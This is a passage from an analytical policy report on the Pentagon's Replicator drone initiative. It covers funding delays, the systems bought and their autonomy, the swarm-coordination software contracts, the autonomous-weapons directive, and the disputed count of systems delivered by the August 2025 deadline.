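The Pentagon legally had to wait for Congress to appropriate the money, but no law required Congress to act six months late. There was nothing to buy until Hicks approved the first tranche just before Christmas 2023, and the appropriation came in March 2024, so the late budget could have held up those systems by about three months at most.

The second year was worse, because money due on 1 October 2024 came nine months late in a programme that had only 24 months. Work did not stop, since existing budget lines continued and the sponsors of the second tranche had found their own funds. But companies had less reason to expand their factories while the next year's orders were in doubt.

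Regulations also slowed testing, which the students list as an obstacle along with reprogramming, resistance and poor coordination in the services, and maintenance. Many military ranges lie within national airspace, so large swarms and long flights need the Federal Aviation Administration's cooperation. Other rules limit the jamming of radio and satellite signals, which makes it hard to find out whether a drone would survive against an enemy that jams them constantly. The shortage of suitable ranges made it harder to check whether products met their contracts.

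Other delays came from habit. Nobody had ever given DIU the authority to classify information, because its job was to bring in commercial technology that was not secret. Replicator needed a guide setting out which facts to protect, and DIU also lacked the expertise to write one. The Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon unit with experience of attritable drones, eventually took over, and the guide was not ready until spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman admit they should have foreseen the problem.

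The students describe a similar mismatch in maintenance. Security rules and limited bandwidth prevented remote software updates, so company technicians had to install new versions in person. That is manageable for a few aircraft at one base but much harder for thousands of drones scattered around the Pacific. The Pentagon had built its procedures for equipment that changes slowly. Officials also had little personal reason to hurry because, in the students' account, they were more likely to be blamed for a mistake than credited for speed.

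Some of the delays resulted from Hicks's decision to launch Replicator by surprise. This protected the plan, but the services started late on planning the training, staffing and supply for machines they did not know they were getting. The students think this planning is the biggest bureaucratic obstacle to getting new equipment into use, however fast the department buys it. They recommend consulting the services earlier next time, but concede that this would give the services more opportunity to object.

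Hicks had already changed her approach by then. In September 2024 Austin announced Replicator 2, which would buy defences against small drones. This time Hicks and Grady had involved the services and commands in the choice, and Hicks phoned each service secretary before Austin signed the order. Replicator 1's 24 months had begun with a speech, but Replicator 2's would begin only once Congress had provided the money. That was a sensible change, though it also meant that a late budget would push the deadline back instead of causing the programme to miss it.

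Hicks deliberately kept the details secret. She wanted China to know that the drones were coming but not which ones, how many or how the military would use them. Before naming a company, the Pentagon also checked the company's defences against hackers and made sure it was using free protection from the National Security Agency. These precautions delayed the announcement of the first tranche until May 2024. They seem to have delayed the drones much less, since deliveries began only a few weeks after the announcement. The secrecy mainly hurt people who needed information to make decisions, especially companies and members of Congress.

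### The "disorganized and confusing" complaints

In December 2023 Hicks visited DIU's headquarters in California and asked technology executives, off the record, what was stopping them from producing more. She came away pleased, but a few days later Politico published an article in which lawmakers and industry figures called the Pentagon's approach "disorganized and confusing". At least three executives from the meeting had complained anonymously to the reporter. Another executive, speaking to Defense News, dismissed the initiative as "baseless PR spin" because nobody would say how much money it had.

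Several chief executives quickly called Beck to say that the article was misleading, and on LinkedIn Christian Brose of the drone company Anduril told the critics to help out and keep quiet. Brose had an interest in staying on good terms with the Pentagon, which announced the following November that it was buying two Anduril drones for Replicator. Others in the industry told Politico that they were not worried, because they trusted the Pentagon to move money around. Hicks and Sherman point out that Hicks approved the first tranche that same week, so the work was on schedule when critics called it a muddle.

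That answers the charge that nothing was happening, but not the complaint about the lack of information. Reporters kept asking Hicks which systems she would buy, at what cost and with whose money, and in mid-December companies could not find a public answer to any of these questions. A large contractor with security clearances could learn more in private than a start-up trying to persuade investors to pay for a production line. DIU, itself part of the Pentagon, wanted to announce more systems than it was allowed to. Hicks and Sherman now concede that disclosing the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

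By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors.

Congress got more information than the public, though not always easily. Kumar's team gave several dozen briefings to members, committees and their staff. The students found that DIU spent far more time dealing with appropriators than it had expected, and that requests for detailed updates continued after the money came through. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether lawmakers knew enough to judge the initiative, and a review of Replicator that the Pentagon's inspector general had opened in July 2024 was still under way.

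### "On track"

Officials repeatedly said Replicator would meet its goal. Kumar said so in December 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator*, and Hicks said so in one of her last speeches, on 10 January 2025. Outsiders could not check these claims because the planned quantities were secret.

GAO's audit of DIU, which came out the next month, did not settle the matter because it did not cover the steering group or its working group. The auditors did find that DIU had set no measurable goals for DIU 3.0, its broader plan to get commercial technology into large-scale use. William Russell, the GAO director responsible, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could build prototypes quickly and now needed ways to measure its progress in delivering at scale. DIU agreed, and in May 2025 it told GAO that a working group would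 set numerical targets. In July 2026 Owen West, who was reorganising the unit, was still describing to DefenseScoop (2026) how he planned to measure its performance and publish the results.

Replicator at least had a target and a date, unlike DIU 3.0. By January 2025, people working on it outside the Pentagon were complaining mostly about its size, and told Robertson that it needed more money and more weapons on order. Brose hoped that Hicks's successors would provide the real scale, which would also benefit Anduril. Hicks left office on 20 January, a little over seven months before the deadline, with the second year's $500 million still before Congress.

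## What was bought and how autonomous it was

The Pentagon has never published a full list of Replicator's purchases. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials had confirmed four aircraft by January 2026: AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X; and Performance Drone Works' C-100. They had also confirmed uncrewed boats without saying which ones. Press reports also listed the Dive-LD, an uncrewed submarine from Anduril.

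The systems the Pentagon named are only a sample, and probably a skewed one, because it had the most reason to hide those that would matter most against China.

| System | Main use | Reach | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Destroying armoured vehicles | About 25 miles; 40 minutes aloft | Flies to the area, tracks a chosen target and steers into it | Choose the target, order the attack or call it off |
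| Altius-600 | Scouting, jamming and relaying signals; one version carries a warhead | About 275 miles; 4 hours aloft | Flies its route and keeps its sensors on a point | Set the route and choose any target |
| Ghost-X | Scouting for ground troops | About 15 miles; over an hour aloft | Flies itself, detects objects and follows them | Decide where to look and judge what it finds |
| C-100 | Scouting and carrying small loads | Several miles; over an hour aloft | Keeps itself stable and flies between set points | Direct the flight and use the payload |
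| Dive-LD | Surveying the seabed and gathering intelligence | Up to 10 days under water | Navigates for the whole mission | Plan the mission and study the data afterwards |
| Uncrewed boats | Patrol and interception | Hundreds of miles | Steer, wait on station and manoeuvre in groups | Set the mission and supervise |

The figures for reach are roughly what the manufacturers advertise. The row for the boats instead describes the small interceptors that DIU asked companies for in January 2024.

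Ukrainian soldiers had used the Switchblade in combat before the Pentagon announced it as a Replicator system, according to Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*. A soldier launches it from a tube and watches its video on a screen. When a suitable vehicle appears, the soldier selects it and orders the attack, and the software keeps the drone pointed at the vehicle until impact. A Javelin missile splits the work between soldier and software in the same way, but with the Switchblade the soldier can spend half an hour looking for a target after launch and can change their mind late in the attack.

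Of the named systems, the Dive-LD operates longest without human help. It must run on its own because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so nobody can steer a deeply submerged vehicle from shore. It is usually used for surveying and carries sensors rather than a weapon. For the best-documented weapon on the list, a soldier chooses the target.

That was typical of drones everywhere. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that most uncrewed systems become useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to their operator. They think nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike.

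### Too short-ranged for the Pacific?

The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems can handle the distances and weather of a war in the Indo-Pacific. The doubt about distance is well founded for the four named aircraft. The Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest point, so a Switchblade launched from Taiwan's coast would run out of range less than a third of the way across. Okinawa, which has the nearest large American bases, is roughly 400 miles from Taiwan, farther than even an Altius-600 could fly.

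One answer is to carry the drones most of the way. Crews can launch an Altius-600 from a tube on an aircraft or a vehicle, and Hicks had imagined larger planes releasing flocks of drones. This works, but it brings back part of the problem Replicator was meant to solve, because the planes and ships that carry the drones are expensive, few and worth attacking.

Short range matters less to troops defending a beach, because an invasion fleet eventually has to come within 25 miles of the shore. Troops on an island also need scouts as much as troops anywhere else. But the drones, and people trained to use them, would have to be on the island before the fighting started. Resupplying them across a blockade would be very difficult.

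The Pentagon replied that the programme included more than the named aircraft. The Department of War's description of the second tranche includes classified "low-cost long-range strike capabilities and maritime uncrewed systems". The objection is right about most of what the Pentagon has shown. The classified systems would answer it if they exist in quantity, but outsiders know neither their range nor their number.

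### How price limits numbers

The number of machines a budget can buy is

*N = B × h ÷ p*

where *B* is the budget, *h* is the share of it spent on hardware and *p* is the average price of one machine with its share of launchers and control stations. Hicks's team had planned on $1 billion over two years, so that is *B* here.

The Pentagon did not announce prices with the systems, so *p* has to be estimated from comparable deals. The low estimate is the price Scharre gave for the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, of around $100,000. The high estimate comes from a possible sale to Taiwan of up to 291 armed Altius-600s, which the State Department approved in June 2024 at an estimated $300 million, or $1.03 million each. This overstates the price of the drone alone, because the package included launchers, ground stations, training and support, and such estimates are usually ceilings.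 The middle row below is calculated as the highest average price at which $700 million would still buy 2,000 machines.

| Average price | 50% spent on hardware | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| $350,000 | 1,429 | 2,000 | 2,571 |
| $1.03 million | 485 | 679 | 873 |

Replicator's budget could easily buy "multiple thousands" of systems at Orlan-10 prices, but not at the Taiwan package price, even if almost none of it went to software or testing.

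Replicator bought a mixture of cheaper and more expensive machines, which makes the trade-off sharper. Suppose 70 percent of the budget goes on hardware and every machine costs either $100,000 or $1.03 million. A purchase of 2,000 machines could then include at most about 537 expensive ones (27 percent), which would use nearly four-fifths of the hardware money. A purchase of 5,000 could include only about 215 (4 percent). Officials who wanted to hit the target had a reason to buy small scouts, while those worried about the Pacific had a reason to buy fewer, longer-ranged weapons. Both could claim to be carrying out Hicks's plan, because she had promised a number without specifying the mix.

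The real limit was somewhat looser than $1 billion because sponsors of the second tranche had to find their own money for hardware. Flying also quotes DIU's statement that existing contracts were "being increased in size and pulled forward". If the Army received a drone in 2025 that it would otherwise have bought in 2027, that drone counts towards the promise, but by 2028 the Army has no more drones than it would have had anyway.

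The military already operated more than 11,000 uncrewed systems, mainly for training, testing and surveillance. The smallest, the Raven, weighs just over four pounds. Another 2,000 machines would have increased that stock by about 18 percent, and 5,000 by about 45 percent. Replicator's machines were supposed to differ from the existing ones in what they could do together.

### Getting different companies' machines to work together

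In February 2024 Captain Alex Campbell, who ran DIU's naval portfolio, said that senior leaders wanted the second tranche to focus on software as well as platforms. One aim was to connect several platforms so they could attack together in heavily defended areas (Albon, *Pentagon’s Replicator effort will focus on software next*, 2024).

A person flying one drone needs a control link and software that keeps the aircraft stable. The drones in a mixed group must also share a map and a clock so that one can find a target that another reports. They need a common message format, a way to avoid collisions, and a rule for assigning tasks and reassigning them whenever the enemy shoots a drone down.

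Each company normally solves these problems for its own products. If machines from six companies have to exchange data and each pair of companies builds its own translator, they need 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 translators, and an update to one company's product can break five of them. With a common standard, they need only six adapters, one per company. The engineering is fairly ordinary, but somebody has to impose the standard on companies that would each prefer their own.

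Dividing targets among drones is fairly easy while communications hold. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten targets, one each, but given an agreed list of targets, ordinary algorithms can find the best one in a fraction of a second. Under jamming, two drones that have lost contact may both attack the same truck, or each may leave it to the other. The software then has to act sensibly on partial and conflicting information, and commanders have to be able to predict what it will do.

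DIU split the job in two and announced seven prototype contracts on 20 November 2024. The communications project was called Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT). C4ISRNet's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) describes it as a sturdier command-and-control backbone, the network that carries orders to the machines and their reports back. Its four contracts went to Viasat, which runs communications satellites; Aalyria, whose software routes data across moving networks; Higher Ground; and IoT/AI. According to Breaking Defense (2024), DIU chose these four from 119 companies and did not disclose the contracts' value or the timetable for the work.

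The other project, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), was for software to coordinate the drones, and 132 companies applied. DIU's aim was "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets across multiple domains", as quoted in Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). According to Army Technology's *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative*, L3Harris was to supply the operators' screens and controls, develop collaborative autonomy and act as systems integrator, making the different companies' parts work together. Anduril was to adapt Lattice, its existing control software. In an announcement carried in ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), the company promised that Lattice would coordinate thousands of machines even without satellite navigation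 or reliable communications. Swarm Aero, a start-up, received the third contract.

These were descriptions of products the companies intended to build and had an interest in selling. The contracts were for prototypes, and DIU signed them nine months before the deadline. Troops had been receiving Replicator hardware for six months by then, so the first machines arrived without the software meant to make them operate as a swarm. Officials could add it later if it worked.

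Bondar and Mande give a reason for doubt. They wrote in mid-2026 that drone makers were still shipping control software that solved the problem only for their own drones, citing AeroVironment's product and Anduril's Lattice. Both companies make Replicator weapons. Firms that sell drones have an interest in software that works best with their own, and Bondar and Mande want the government to own the common layer. A month before they wrote, the Army had begun a sprint at Fort Carson to get its suppliers' systems to exchange data.

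Such software is needed partly because small drones take so many people to operate. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. At that rate, flying a thousand drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. Collaborative autonomy could reduce the number of pilots without removing the commander, but a commander who supervises more drones has less time to think about each attack.

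### What a weapon needs before it can choose its own targets

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the original in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Hicks signed the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator.

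The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a soldier who sends a drone against six tanks in a column is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software tracks the tanks and times the shot. If the soldier sends the drone to search a valley and attack any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous.

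An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development begins and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

Before development, officials check that the weapon's design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input. The officials also review the risks to people and things that are not targets, the testing plans, and a preliminary legal opinion. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has met these requirements in tests under realistic conditions, with an adversary trying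 to interfere. The testers must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, but they must still go through rigorous testing and leave room for human judgment. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against incoming missiles and other equipment are also exempt, as are non-lethal systems that interfere with equipment without physical force. The directive does not cover unarmed machines.

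Most of the named Replicator systems would therefore not have needed the reviews. The scouts and the submarine are unarmed in their usual roles. The Switchblade is semi-autonomous when used as its makers describe, and so is an armed Altius-600 if an operator chooses its target.

The coordinating software is harder to classify. If it only divides up targets that a person has already selected, the group remains semi-autonomous. If it also finds the targets and assigns drones to attack them, the drones and software together are selecting and engaging targets as the directive defines it. Upgrading an existing weapon in this way would require both reviews unless an exemption applied. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover targeting software explicitly, since officials tend to read it as being about the drone. The existing wording arguably covers such software already, because it depends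 on what a system does, but officials can read it either way, which makes it a weak check when people are in a hurry.

### Whether the directive slowed Replicator

There is no public evidence that it did. The Harvard students listed testing regulations among the obstacles, but their examples were about airspace and jamming.

Little about the reviews is public. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, the month of Hicks's launch speech, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process under the new version of the directive, but that the details were classified. That November, a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any fully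 autonomous lethal weapon was under assessment, according to Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Hicks had said that Replicator's systems were not synonymous with autonomous weapons.

A long delay in review was unlikely, because the people involved were well placed to move a promising weapon through. As deputy secretary, Hicks could waive the reviews under the directive in cases of urgent military need. Admiral Grady, who ran Replicator's steering group with her, sat on both reviews as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Michael Horowitz, whose team had advised her that enough systems were close to ready, had led the policy office that revised the directive. The same overlap meant that some of the officials who would judge whether a Replicator weapon was safe enough had also promised to deliver it by August 2025.

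The directive may still have influenced what got built. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review under the older version "incredibly rigorous". A programme manager with 24 months might well have preferred a weapon that did not need that review. This choice would not show up as a delay in the schedule, because the manager would never have submitted a weapon for review. The absence of reviews before 2019 fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the technology was not good enough or that commanders did not want it.

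In 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, lengthening it from 15 pages to 24 and adding a flow chart and a working group to advise programmes. But Breaking Defense found that the revision placed no major new limits on developing these weapons.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year after that. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

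A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any quick revision that would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much protection the existing rules provide, because the department has said very little about how it applies them to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

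The Pentagon's answer to such worries was misleading. An official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop", a phrase that usually means a person approves each attack. The directive contains no such requirement. Horowitz (2025) had tried to correct this mistake a year earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean approving every shot or deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that will then pick its own targets.

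Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. That is a fair point about reliability, since commanders have good reason to avoid a drone that might attack their own troops. It is less reassuring about the decision to use force, because a weapon can work perfectly and still leave people with little say in that decision. Horowitz wanted Congress to legislate on that issue. The Senate's defense bill, as of June 2026, would have written some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also have barred the military from planning attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment, but it did not define what that judgment had to involve.

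## What had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline

Two years after Hicks's speech, the military had probably received between several hundred and a little over a thousand Replicator systems, and it had thousands more on order. Hicks had promised to field multiple thousands, so on the public evidence the initiative missed its goal. That evidence is thin, because the Pentagon has never published a total and nearly everything outsiders know about the count comes from two people from DIU.

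Hegseth described Replicator's progress to the Senate Armed Services Committee in his *FY26 Written Posture Statement* (2025), ten weeks before the deadline. Allen spoke at Brookings in the final week before it. On the day of the deadline, 28 August, Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, took questions from reporters after a conference panel, according to Aviation Today. The last two rows of the table are later assessments by people outside the Pentagon.

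| Date | Speaker | Position at the time | What they said | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Hegseth | Secretary of defense | "Enormous strides toward" multiple thousands | Delivery and fielding, with no figure |
| 21 August 2025 | T.S. Allen | Former director of Replicator 1 | Hundreds by the time he left, thousands more ordered | Delivered; contracted |
| 28 August 2025 | Sarah Pearson | Serving DIU official | "Hundreds, not multiple 1,000s" | Fielded |
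| September 2025, repeated January 2026 | Congressional Research Service | Adviser to Congress | Only hundreds by summer 2025, citing one former official | Fielded |
| June 2026 | Hicks and Sherman | Out of government since January 2025 | Cannot say whether the goal was met | Delivered |

"Strides" toward the target could mean almost any number of systems delivered. The Washington Times (2025) reported the next day that, according to Hegseth, Replicator had already fielded thousands of systems in the air and at sea. If so, it would have reached its goal more than two months early, which neither Allen nor Pearson claimed in August.

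### Where "hundreds" comes from

The figure Allen gave at Brookings covered only the period up to his departure, which Hicks and Sherman put in June, but later accounts omitted that date. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) reported Allen's view that the goal was on track when he left.

In September the Congressional Research Service turned this into a statement about the deadline, and other outlets took the figure from it. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* credited the research service. So did The Washington Times (2025) in a November investigation, although its reporter had talked to a dozen people, including some who had worked directly with Replicator. MeriTalk attributed Allen's numbers to "officials familiar with the program". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful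 transition’ for Replicator initiative* referred to several current and former officials but named only Allen and Pearson. Readers who saw "hundreds" in all these places might think many people had confirmed it, but only two had done so by name.

Pearson is in some ways the better source, because she still worked at DIU and was speaking on the day of the deadline, but it is unclear what she was counting. Aviation Today understood her to mean Switchblades alone, and described her remark as the first official number for them. But "multiple 1,000s" echoes Hicks's promise about the whole programme, which suggests that she was comparing the total with the goal. In that case, the military had fewer than 1,000 Replicator systems in use. If she meant only Switchblades, the total would also include the scouts, boats and other weapons.

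The delivery rate also makes a total of 2,000 unlikely. Deliveries began in May 2024, so Allen's figure covers about 56 weeks. Even if "hundreds" meant 999, the military had received fewer than 18 systems a week on average. To reach 2,000, it would have needed about 100 a week for the ten weeks or so after he left. Production could have sped up that much, but that is hard to reconcile with a DIU official saying "hundreds" at the end of those ten weeks.

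The Switchblade seems to have been behind schedule on either reading of Pearson's remark. In 2024 the Army said it would buy and field more than 1,000 of them under Replicator over the following year. Those orders alone would have supplied half of the 2,000 systems that "multiple thousands" requires at minimum.

### What is still secret

The Pentagon has classified both the number of systems it fielded and its target. Executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they did not know the target, but Pearson said that DIU had told industry "exactly how much" it wanted. Both accounts could be right if each company knew its own order but not the total.

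In late August 2025, a defense official told DefenseScoop that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition" of proven Replicator systems to the people who would use them. The official would not discuss the programme's status, cost or progress.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General began an evaluation in July 2024 that might have settled some of this. It ended on 2 September 2025, five days after the deadline, with *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), but the whole report is classified and the office has not released a redacted version. The Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as ongoing in January 2026.

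The inspector general asked whether the first tranche could meet the operational needs of the Indo-Pacific Command. That question covers the doubts about range and weather, and is arguably more useful than how many machines arrived. The answer is classified, though members of Congress with the right access can presumably read it. The secrecy does not indicate that the answer was bad, because an assessment of how American weapons would perform against China would be classified whatever it found.

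No Replicator total appeared in 2026 either. The closest figures are in the November announcement, carried by Newsroom America, of deliveries to US forces in the Middle East. It listed more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines besides the 1,300 attack drones. But it covered only one region and one year, and the department did not say whether any of the machines came from Replicator contracts.

### Why deliveries fell behind

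On 26 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal published the best-known account of what went wrong. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, it found that some systems were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the quantities needed. Some were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. Officials also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* says the Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the programme, who said the military was also struggling to work out how to use some of the systems in the field.

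People who ran Replicator have confirmed part of this. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge in an endnote that some of the nominated systems needed more hardware or software development. Kumar said at Brookings that DIU had deliberately backed some new products that might not work, partly to bring new companies into the business. She thought some would eventually be "game changing" but had not achieved everything they needed to in two years. Industry sources complained to The Washington Times that DIU had favoured newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Backing unproven products was a defensible way to build an industry, but a strange choice for officials who had promised thousands of machines by a fixed date.

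Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for the small drones. Responsible Statecraft contrasts the Switchblade 600, at well over $100,000, with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. The comparison is unfair, since a $300 drone cannot do everything that a weapon with a 25-mile range can. Kumar gave a more useful range of about $150,000 to $200,000 for an American drone, and thought the Pentagon should aim for $10,000 to $50,000. If 70 percent of Replicator's planned $1 billion went on hardware, it would still buy between 3,500 and about 4,700 drones at the prices she gave for American drones. The price of small drones therefore does not explain why only hundreds arrived, though the cost of the classified long-range weapons and boats might.

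Slow production is a more plausible explanation for the delay in the small drones. Kumar recalled, though not with certainty, that AeroVironment was making Switchblades only in single digits when Replicator adopted them, but she did not say over what period. The company's chief executive told investors in December 2024 that deliveries for Replicator had begun. In March 2025, the company reported that high winds and wildfires in southern California had interrupted its manufacturing and supply chain. Hicks and Sherman mention the interruption as a possible cause of delay but note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

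DIU was slowest to recognise the problem of software. Kumar said that after Hicks's speech "we all went to hardware", and that she wished she had thought about software earlier. DIU then spent about six months collecting data from across the department before developers could make much progress on autonomy. By Kumar's account, the department still could not make large groups of drones work together at the deadline, whether of one type or several. She thought this became much harder above about 30 drones, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands DIU was aiming for.

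In tests in California that summer, drones failed to launch, the steering on uncrewed boats broke down, and software for identifying objects made errors, according to Mezha's account of the Journal's report. Responsible Statecraft reports that two autonomous boats collided off the Californian coast because of a software fault. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator, although it is not clear that the paused work was part of the initiative.

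DIU responds that tests are supposed to go wrong. "They're blowing up some boats," Kumar said approvingly, and Pearson argued that it was better for two machines to collide than for a person to get hurt. The argument is a good one for testing, since a programme that never lost a boat would probably be testing too gently, but it is a poor defence of the schedule. Engineers can fix a steering fault found in the second month and test again, but by the last summer they had little time left to do so.

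Former officials also blamed the change of administration. One told The Washington Times that Trump's appointees had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it came from the Biden years. Another said that the services had bought fewer drones during the transition and that DIU had made purchases of its own to compensate. These officials had a reason to blame their successors. Hegseth had praised the initiative in written testimony in June, but that is weak evidence that it was a priority. A fall in purchases would have mattered more, and the Pentagon could confirm or refute the reported fall by publishing its orders.

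The record does not show how much each cause contributed. The late budgets must have made it harder for companies to expand, but they cannot explain the boats' steering failures. The new administration cannot be responsible for the unfinished products that Hicks approved in 2023 and 2024. A reasonable guess is that production delays held back the Switchblade, while immature technology held back the boats and the coordinating software.

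### The argument over whether it succeeded

Allen summed up his two years as "sort of mission accomplished". Pearson told reporters that DIU considered the problem "to have been met", in the same answer that gave the figure of hundreds. She said DIU regarded Replicator as a prototype effort, which it was now handing over to the services. Hicks had not described it that way, and DIU had bought plenty of prototypes before Replicator existed.

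A better argument for Replicator's success is that the drones were still on the way, since weapons ordered in one year often arrive in the next. Hicks and Sherman think the goal may have been reached in the months after the deadline, though nobody has published evidence that it was. If it was, Replicator was a little late, which would still be quick for the Pentagon.

On whether Replicator met the deadline, Hicks and Sherman write, "We cannot say for sure; if not, we cannot say why." They maintain that it was on track when they left in January 2025 and that they have known only what is public since then. Their answer is a fair description of what they know, but it is too cautious as an assessment of the evidence, because their discussion of the deadline quotes Allen, whose figure stops in June, and leaves out Pearson, whose figure continues past June.

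Some troops did benefit. The Army brigade that Allen described had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later it had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and had used them in exercises. Allen called this going "from zero to one". He also thought that ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered. Taken literally, that means a few thousand drones rather than a few hundred, so even if Replicator had met its goal, it would have supplied roughly enough for ground forces alone.

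Allen expected Replicator's largest effect to be at sea, where it had pushed the Navy to buy uncrewed boats from newer companies. He predicted that the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of these boats by the late 2020s. However, Allen had helped to start the work, and most of the boats counted in his forecast had not yet arrived.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had succeeded Aquilino at the Indo-Pacific Command, gave the most encouraging assessment from a user of the program. Asked in December 2025 what had become of Replicator, he quoted the film *Young Frankenstein*: "It's alive." Hicks and Sherman quote him as saying that his forces were conducting live exercises with it, out of public view, and had made even greater progress in recent months. Paparo had a stake in the result because he had talked of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones if China tried to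 invade.

His remarks are good evidence that the work survived a change of president, which many Pentagon initiatives do not. They are weak evidence of how many machines had been delivered, since a force can hold an exercise with a few dozen. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reported that by then the effort had also passed from DIU to DAWG and was turning to larger attack drones with longer range. The move to larger drones makes sense if the small ones in the first purchases could not do what Paparo needed.

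Replicator's supporters often say the drones were secondary and the real aim was to change how the Pentagon buys things. Hicks said something like this from the start, so it is not simply an excuse. Kumar pointed to practical gains, such as a standard way to help small companies defend their networks and a method for deciding early what to classify. Allen said the services had made the great majority of the purchases themselves and were now comfortable asking commercial companies for solutions. He thought they might run "five or six" Replicators of their own with the money Congress had just approved.

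It is hard to tell how much credit Replicator deserves for this. Doug Beck, who resigned from DIU in August 2025, told The Washington Times that Hegseth's later reforms showed how serious the secretary was about taking the transformation further. But the war in Ukraine might have led Hegseth to order the same changes without Replicator. His Pentagon also appeared to have sidelined the steering group through which Hicks had driven the programme, and Kumar considered that kind of leadership essential to repeating the programme. The newer manufacturers were also still unproven. In a follow-up article, The Washington Times (2025) reported that many of them were looking ahead to final tests in 2026 before full-scale production.

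William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, told the institute's publication, Responsible Statecraft, that the delays were "totally predictable". He said nothing in the history of Pentagon weapons development had made progress in major areas within 18 months. That is an overstatement, because the mine-resistant trucks for Iraq reached troops about that fast. His case was stronger when he asked how the Pentagon could test new technology properly before buying it in bulk, and what strategy the drones were meant to serve.

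A commentary in Defense One (2026) called Replicator's approach "ad-hoc" and "hardware-first", and described its successor as an attempt to correct both faults. Kumar had already conceded that the approach was hardware-first. "Ad-hoc" is harsher than the record supports, since Replicator had a steering group, a charter and weekly progress reports, but it does describe how Hicks's team found the money.

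Replicator failed to deliver the promised number of drones on time, and the software meant to coordinate them was even further behind. It did get new weapons into some units within two years and gave the services orders and suppliers to build on. Whether it changed the buying process depends on what the services do without a deputy secretary reading the weekly reports.

### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

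Greenwalt, who predicted that Replicator would fail under the normal rules, came closest to the outcome. The services led most of the purchases, and the public record does not show thousands of systems in the field by August 2025. He had also warned that the services would nominate projects that were far from ready, which matches what the Journal later reported.

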